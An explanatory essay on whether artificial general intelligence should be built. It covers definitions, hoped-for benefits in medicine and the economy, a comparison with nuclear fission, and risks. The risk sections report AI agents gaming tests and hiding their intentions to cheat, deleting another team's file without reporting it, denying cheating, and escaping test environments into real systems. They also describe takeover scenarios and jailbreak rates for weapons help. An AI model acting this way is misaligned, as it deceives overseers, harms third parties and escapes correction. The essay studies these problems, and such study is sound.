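# Should artificial general intelligence be built? The arguments, and the comparison with nuclear fission and fusion

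## What would it mean to build AGI, or not to build it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they can. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. Supporters expect faster science, better medicine and far more wealth. Critics fear that it could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Many people share both the hopes and the fears, including some who are trying to build AGI. Supporters and critics alike often compare AGI with nuclear fission, which scientists discovered in 1938 and which led to atomic bombs and power stations within two decades.

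AGI falls between narrow AI and superintelligence. Narrow AI works in a single domain, such as reading mammograms or predicting protein structures. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Researchers dispute where each of these begins. The dispute matters because some people want to ban or delay one or more of them, and a ban has to define what it covers.

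### Where the boundaries lie

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. The term has since become shorthand for all kinds of capable systems, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Most definitions still compare the machine with a person, but they differ in how capable that person is. Expert surveys often ask about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical human, one of several definitions that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system at the 99th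 percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A machine could meet the typical-human definition years before it reached the 99th percentile.

Hendrycks and colleagues also try to quantify AGI. They took ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence (reasoning, working memory, visual processing and so on), gave each a tenth of the total, and tested models on the kinds of task psychologists set for people. A score of 100% would count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now out of date, so the 57% doesn't show how close current models are to AGI. The unevenness matters more, because a model could score 90% on this scale and still be unable to store new long-term memories, which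 would rule it out of many jobs. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile instead of a total. They would rank a system against a sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties separately, and they expect a serious weakness in any one of them to leave the system unable to do some things most people can.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel tried Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first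 large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Informed people therefore disagree about whether AGI came years ago, has just arrived or is still to come. If Huang is right, the world has already built AGI, and the open question is how much further to go.

The lower boundary of AGI is no clearer. Musser distinguishes how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do, which discussions of AGI tend to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. How to classify ChatGPT is disputed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still class it as narrow AI, along with Siri and Alexa. But the article defines narrow AI as a system that has a single function and can't adapt to new goals, which is hard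 to reconcile with people asking ChatGPT for legal letters, computer code and marriage advice. Perhaps the problem is dividing AI into only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels of generality that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed in 2025, and today's systems would presumably fall somewhere in the middle.

With superintelligence, a great deal can hang on one verb. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban it. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains. Matching humans across a broad range of domains is roughly what most people mean by AGI. But the sponsors' wording in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil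 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* has only "exceeds". With "match", the ban catches AGI. Without it, AGI might stay legal until it overtook people. (Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.)

President Trump added to the confusion that same month with an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times published the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set. A spam filter meets that definition, so American government statements about "Super Intelligence" are about AI in general.

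### What existing systems can do

Existing tools have meanwhile become very broad. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which test the use of ordinary computer software. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to explore to find the goal. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% there in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. He produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean,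 a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Mathematicians and AI companies have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

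It is less clear how far such skill carries over to ordinary life. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can settle the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, so it still fails a good share of practical jobs. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Making do with existing tools would mean keeping machines that already write software, operate computers and prove theorems.

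### Five answers

People give at least five answers to the question of whether to build AGI, and public argument often blurs them. One is to build it as fast as possible. Trump comes close to this. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces a race that America intends to win. (Given how he uses the word, he may not have had AGI in mind at all.)

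Google DeepMind proposes building AGI with safeguards. Its researchers Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want defences ready by then. They would restrict access and watch for abuse to prevent outsiders from misusing a model. A model could also go wrong by itself, and here they rely first on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. They would add monitoring and access controls in case alignment fails.

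PauseAI, a campaign group that started in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until somebody knows how to make them safe. Some AI laboratories have also proposed slowdowns. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, would build only narrow AI, or something close to it. He uses the term "tool AI" for systems that stay under human control and serve particular purposes.

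Another option is a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar have proposed one for superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders, a penalty they compare with the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their bill would separately pause the development of other advanced AI, but only until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

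Not building AGI may mean giving up some AI that already exists. The Sanders–Casar bill would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models can do that. *Reason* concludes that the bill would ban AI already in use, which seems right if the sponsors describe current models accurately. Whether that counts against the bill depends on how dangerous one thinks current models are.

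### Fission, fusion and the chain reaction

A dual-use technology can be used for both good and harm. Almost any tool fits that description to some degree, so the term is most useful where the harm is large and hard to separate from the benefit. Nuclear fission is the standard example. AI developers already face this difficulty. They would like to delete dangerous abilities from a model, but Shah and colleagues report that nobody has found a reliable way to do it, and that deletion may damage useful abilities too.

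Fission is the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, the nucleus usually breaks into two smaller ones and releases two or three more neutrons. Each split releases about 50 million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom. The new neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, creating a chain reaction.

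What happens next depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction gives off heat at the constant rate needed in a power station. If *k* is 2, the number of fissions doubles with every generation, and in a bomb a generation lasts around ten billionths of a second. Eighty doublings would split nearly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

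Reactors avoid this partly by using dilute fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors burn fuel with 3 to 5%, and bombs use about 90%. Luckily, slightly under 1% of the neutrons emerge late, some by many seconds, and designers arrange the core so that the reaction can't keep going without them. That leaves time to insert rods that absorb neutrons. A power reactor can overheat and spread radioactive material, but it can't explode like an atomic bomb.

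So the calculations that let an engineer hold *k* at 1 also help a weapons designer to raise it. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and every ordinary uranium reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. The United States built its first large reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, to make plutonium for weapons, and only later used reactors to generate electricity. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, heard of the Riemann proof, he likened it to a private company announcing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium", which is more enriched than most power stations need but less enriched than the uranium in a typical bomb.

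Fusion joins light nuclei, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen that combine into helium. Weight for weight, it yields about four times as much energy as fission. But nuclei repel one another, so they join only under extreme heat and pressure. A hydrogen bomb creates these conditions by setting off a fission bomb inside it. A fusion power station would have to hold its fuel at more than 100 million degrees without destroying itself. Nobody yet runs one commercially, so the weapon has come long before the power station.

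### What a comparison of costs and benefits needs

Weighing AGI's benefits against its dangers requires a comparison with a world without AGI, which would also be dangerous. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better science might cure. Pandemics and nuclear war would remain possible. And if one developer chose not to build AGI, somebody else might still build it.

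Engineers have decades of operating records for reactors, but nobody has such records for machines smarter than people, so any figure for the chance of catastrophe is a judgement. These judgements differ even within one company. While Shah and colleagues plan for safe AGI at Google DeepMind, Swante Scholz, a software engineer there who was speaking only for himself, told supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill that the "most likely outcome" of the present course is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Waiting for better evidence doesn't solve the problem because, as Shah and colleagues observe, people have to prepare for the worst harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them.

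A toy calculation shows how these pieces fit together. Let *V* be the value of a world that survives without AGI, and *B* the extra value that AGI would bring if all went well. Let *p* be the chance of extinction with AGI and *q* the chance without it, and count extinction as zero. Building is then worth (1 − *p*)(*V* + *B*) on average, and not building is worth (1 − *q*)*V*. Building comes out ahead when

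*p* < 1 − (1 − *q*)*V* / (*V* + *B*).

Suppose AGI would make the world 10% better. If the world without it were perfectly safe, the highest acceptable risk would be about 9%. If the world without it carried a 2% risk, the limit would rise to about 11%. These hypothetical numbers illustrate how the highest acceptable risk depends on the risk the world would face without AGI.

*V* and *B* also have to be in the same unit. US agencies often use money, through the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, then together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure used in US policy. This works tolerably well for road barriers. But at that value, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, and that sum probably doesn't mean anything. One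 can count lives, years of life or welfare instead, but then one has to decide whether to include people who aren't born yet.

The toy calculation also treats extinction like any other large loss. Engineers can change a reactor's design after an accident, but nobody would be left to change anything after extinction. Many people think this calls for a different rule, such as a limit on the chance of extinction regardless of the benefits, or extra weight for waiting because people can reverse a delay but not an extinction. Both rules have drawbacks, since the deaths that occur during a delay are also irreversible, and a limit of zero would forbid nearly everything, including doing nothing, which carries some risk too.

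## What could AGI give that people lack now?

In the toy calculation, *B* was the extra value of a world in which AGI went well. People who expect *B* to be large usually start from the scarcity of skilled thought. Training a cancer researcher takes decades, and her skill is lost when she retires. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. If the model could do the work of a researcher, tutor or lawyer, the world would gain an enormous number of each at once.

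### Faster medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made one of the most detailed forecasts of what advanced AI might do. He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guessed that it would make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by perhaps 95%, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

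Amodei thinks that a small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a way of editing genes. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and they could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He infers that biology is short of ingenuity, and that much more ingenuity would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

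This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. CRISPR seems an obvious missed chance only in hindsight, and nobody has counted the odd bacterial sequences that turned out to be useless. Some of the extrapolations are also doubtful. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in the century of progress he promises, and reaching his figure of 95% would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died, and Amodei concedes that slowing ageing would take quite different treatments.

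He thought AI of this kind could arrive as early as 2026, and his 5 to 10 years start only when it does, so it is too early to expect the cures.

### Wealth, expertise and protection

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that cheaper research should make people richer. They cite an estimate that each dollar spent on research returns at least $4 to society, and perhaps more than $20 including gains to health and to other countries. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined AGI giving everyone on Earth a standard of living that people in rich countries would call respectable. World output would have to rise tenfold, about as much as it rose between 1820 and 2010. Russell put the value of the extra income at $13,500 trillion, more than a hundred times what the world now produces in a year.

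The $4 and $20 are averages over past research, though. Researchers tend to take up the most promising projects first, so ten times as much research may not earn the same average return. Shah and colleagues suspect that AGI could avoid this decline by combining ideas from distant fields, but they don't estimate how large the effect would be.

Cheaper expertise might help people more directly. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, 57% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries couldn't read a simple text. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that world output in 2100 would be 56% higher if every child reached basic skills. An AI tutor could teach each child individually. In one large experiment, people who practised with GPT-4 did better on mathematics problems from an American college entrance test. A small firm or a village clinic could also get advice that only large institutions can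 afford now.

AGI could also protect people from other dangers. Amodei hopes scientists will be able to design vaccines against almost any new virus, and Shah and colleagues want AI to find and repair weaknesses in the software that runs power grids and other essential services. In the toy calculation, this protection lowers *p*, the chance of extinction with AGI, because *p* covers extinction from any cause. Whether *p* falls overall depends on how much new danger AGI adds.

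### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

The best evidence that AGI could provide abundant researchers comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI claims that they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and a solution to an algebra question open since the 1940s, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a task by itself, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000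 problems, so most attempts produced nothing that the company thought worth publishing, but these failures matter little when each attempt takes so little computing.

A theorem in algebra will change few people's lives, so physics may be a better guide to practical research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day, but no physicist would have the background to attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked and found mistakes in their own solutions. This is cheap expertise of the kind Shah and colleagues describe, at least when someone has already worked out what to calculate.

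Chandra and colleagues also ask why AI agents working alone haven't made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and an interesting question about it. In the researchers' experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find dull, and when a problem is too hard, they are bad at switching to an easier one that is still worth solving. The researchers admit they can't quantify this. Research can already go much faster when a person chooses the direction. In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes guiding Claude through a real calculation and finishing a paper in two weeks that would normally take him a year.

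Biology is closer to what Amodei had in mind, but the evidence there is harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern, somewhat like CRISPR, beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses. Anthropic said an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for such a search, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The company claimed only the pattern as new, acknowledging that earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

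Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its work, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists can't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

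If Anthropic is right, its agents took 21 hours to find something that specialists had considered worth years of work, which would be impressive even though the specialists found it first. The speed would mean much less if the Copenhagen findings had somehow reached the model. Either way, the agents sped up only the step of noticing the system. Anthropic's scientists didn't know what it does when the company announced the discovery, and finding out takes experiments. Amodei thinks cleverer researchers would have seen much sooner what CRISPR could be used for, and this new system is a fair test of his view.

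### The effect on the economy so far

If AI were already making people much richer, national accounts should eventually show it. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how the boom in data centres has affected GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But American firms import most of the equipment, and imports don't add to GDP, so the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Share prices rose with the boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more, and this brings the total to about 0.6%.

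These figures measure the effect of spending money on AI, and would be much the same if the data centres stood idle. The benefits that Amodei and Shah and colleagues promise would appear as higher productivity, meaning more output from the same work, which Furman left out of the estimate. He thinks a small gain has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), similarly finds that American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but that most of the improvement began before the current kind of AI spread, and that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

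Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think large and lasting gains are likely. New general-purpose technologies often pay off late. As Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate, factories before electricity ran their machines by belts from one central engine, and electric power allowed a better layout only once owners were willing to redesign the building. Firms may have to reorganise themselves around AI in the same way. Economists disagree widely about how large the gains will then be. Among the forecasts that Shah and colleagues collect, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add no more than 0.9% to US GDP over ten years, whereas other researchers find it plausible that the world economy could be growing by more than 30% a year in 2045. Low productivity gains in 2026 are consistent with both forecasts, since the faster growth could come later.

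### What intelligence can't hurry

Amodei discusses at length the obstacles to what AGI could provide. Cells and animals take time to grow, so more intelligence does little for a laboratory that is waiting for them. Some data don't exist until somebody builds an instrument to collect them, which takes workers, materials and permits. Better designs help, but construction still takes time. AI's own construction boom also competes with other construction. Furman points out that the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages house-building.

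Checking results also takes time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the limit on growth will be people's capacity to verify AI's work, because machines will produce it far faster than people can examine it. That would help explain why mathematics has advanced first. OpenAI released many of its proofs in Lean, so that computers can check them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. No computer program can yet check a drug's safety that way, so doctors have to give the drug to people and wait. Having one AI check another would save time, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots.

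Politics also slows progress. Governments decide how much testing a drug needs, and voters may reject a technology that works. Amodei counts nuclear power among the inventions held back by regulation or misplaced fear, though opponents of nuclear power would dispute that. AGI wouldn't necessarily remove these obstacles, even if it were clever enough to get round them. As Amodei says, an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner.

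Distribution may be the hardest of these problems for AGI to solve, because the knowledge often already exists. Measles still kills about 100,000 people a year, most of them young children, although a cheap vaccine has existed since 1963. Teachers have known how to teach reading for much longer, yet more than half of ten-year-olds in poorer countries can't read a simple text. AI tutors might be cheap enough to change that, but a child would still need a device, electricity and a reason to keep going. Amodei says that wiping out infectious disease everywhere depends on poverty and inequality as well as science.

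These bottlenecks would limit the gains from faster research but not eliminate them. Suppose scientists take five years to find a new drug, and companies take another seven to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. If AI made the first stage ten times as fast, the whole process would take seven and a half years instead of 12. That is only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant research couldn't bring the total below seven years. But patients would get the drug four and a half years sooner. If it prevents 100,000 deaths a year, that would save 450,000 lives.

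AI might also shorten the other seven years. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so companies need huge trials to show that it works. Trials can show this faster when a drug has a dramatic effect, and regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in about nine months. Amodei thinks a really good drug could get through in about a year. The 12 years in the example would then shrink to one and a half, an eightfold speedup. Most of the time saved would come from the trials, so the speedup depends heavily on whether AI finds drugs that work much better than today's.

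Getting a century of progress in a decade would also require scientists to pursue many discoveries at once. Amodei thinks that many of the important ones, perhaps most, don't depend on each other. If he is wrong and each advance has to wait for the results of the last, only six or seven would fit into ten years, even at a year and a half each. Treatments for ageing would take the longest to test, because finding out whether people live to 150 would normally take the rest of their lives. Amodei hopes scientists will find a reliable measure of ageing that shows early whether a treatment is working.

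## What could go wrong if it is built?

Most of AGI's dangers come from the same abilities as its benefits. An AI that could design a vaccine could probably also design a virus, and a company that could run a million AI researchers could use them as hackers instead. People could lose control of AGI, somebody could use it to kill, a small group could use it to seize power, or rival countries could go to war over it.

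### Four routes to disaster

Developers can't write goals directly into a large model, so they set it tasks, score the results and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Penalising models for this can lead them to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised models whose written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under heavy training, the models kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down.

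Suppose such a system is much more capable than people, runs as millions of copies and does most of its developer's work. It could probably get more of whatever it has learned to pursue if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off. So it has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, to spread to machines they don't control, and to stop obeying once it can win. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures on this danger by Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems run the world and even a president can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die. Even if everyone survived, a takeover would be an existential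 catastrophe because it would end human self-determination.

People could misuse an AI even if nothing were wrong with its goals. A terrorist group could get past a commercial model's safeguards, or download a model that its developer had published, and use it to make a weapon that the group lacked the expertise to make alone. Engineered viruses worry people most because they spread by themselves. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that trials of how much Anthropic's models help with biological weapons have produced worrying results, and that the company has blocked some possible attempts to misuse its models.

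Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, measures how well such safeguards hold. A single attempt to extract help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, about 24 of them would give an even chance of at least one success against Astra. In practice, turning a chatbot's answer into a weapon would take much more work. A company can also ban a user who keeps asking, although nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (July 2026), an essay in the magazine Persuasion, argues that the same AI could quickly develop vaccines. It could, but a virus can cross the world in weeks, and even the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test.

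A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to fire, leak plans or strike. AGI could do much of their work without objecting. A president or chief executive with sole control of the best system could use it to watch opponents, break into their computers and command an army of drones, and would need hardly anyone's consent. Someone could also train a model that would secretly serve them once everyone else relied on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which presumably includes such secret loyalty, as low for the company's models at the time. Ordinary alignment does not protect against a coup, since a perfectly obedient AI would help a dictator carry one out.

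War could start before anyone finishes building AGI. Suppose one country is about to get a system that could find a rival's submarines or disable its missiles. The rival may bomb the data centres now rather than face a far stronger enemy next year, and the first country, expecting this, may attack even sooner. Commanders who can't keep up with enemy machines will also want to let their own machines decide when to fire. (Racing to build AGI also leaves developers less time for safety, which makes them more likely to lose control of it.) Such a war could go nuclear. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* discusses a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, which concluded that the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone. Those warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

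Misuse, dictatorship and war can all happen even if AI does exactly what its owners want. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that general intelligence itself may endanger whoever has it, so even a well-aligned AGI would inherit the danger. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. The comparison is lopsided, because horseshoe crabs are a group of species and humans are one, and most unintelligent species have died out too. But building a hydrogen bomb does require intelligence. Klotz wants more caution, but doesn't call for abandoning AI research.

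### The argument that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their subject is superintelligence, though an AGI that could do AI research might get there quickly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and neither choose nor understand the goals that result.
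2. A superintelligence grown in this way will have goals that differ from the ones people intended.
3. Almost any such goal, pursued to the full, leaves no room for people, who use up resources and might build a rival.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. People won't get a second try, because the first serious failure will kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. To show how an AI can end up with the wrong goals, they point to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that supply none.

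The book's title states a near certainty, which requires near certainty about every premise. If each of the five premises had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 59% chance, which is a terrible risk but well short of near certainty.

Critics dispute different premises. The essay in Persuasion denies that a machine can meaningfully exceed human intelligence, because intelligence, like beauty, is a judgement rather than a measurable quantity. But to win a conflict, a superintelligence would only have to beat people at things like hacking, persuasion and designing weapons, whether or not intelligence can be measured. The essay also says that AI can't improve itself forever, since nearly every process levels off. This is surely true, but AI might level off far above people. The essay calls the idea that AI will form its own goals and exterminate humanity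 preposterous, and points out that users can now read a chatbot's deliberations. Reading them helps, but the models in the experiment that Vaid describes learned to leave their intentions out.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes its conclusion in its definition of intelligence. They define intelligence as skill at predicting and steering events, so a superintelligence would defeat humanity almost by definition. This leaves open whether any machine could become that skilled.

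In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't fully explain its premises, and doubts that humanity gets only one try at making powerful AI safe. She argues that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from a system too weak to take over may not apply to one that can. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the matter as open, which seems fair.

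Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book doesn't provide the evidence its title requires. They run a company that is trying to automate work, and critics have told them it will destroy the world. Their charge of unfalsifiability has some force, because if a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, good behaviour today proves very little. Bad behaviour is more informative, and researchers now have many examples to study.

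### What current systems do

Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

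Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, unless they have only taught their models to pass this kind of test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to prevent that. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment tests because they have learned to game them. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cheats in a million runs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the worry that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when a lot is. That may be true, though a takeover would require much more planning than deleting a colleague's file to finish a chore.

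The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

Agents also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running on one model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went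 on to cheat themselves. When Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Much of this apparent contagion may come from agents misunderstanding what the rules allow. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without seeing another agent cheat, compared with 4 of 68 when the sentence was left out. All the tasks were programming problems, and every agent in the networks obeyed the rule on its next problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But according to Fakti, it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so a clean record in one setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

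Some agents have got out of their test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that this error, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. According to a critic whose complaints thezvi lists, the company later retreated from that letter. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

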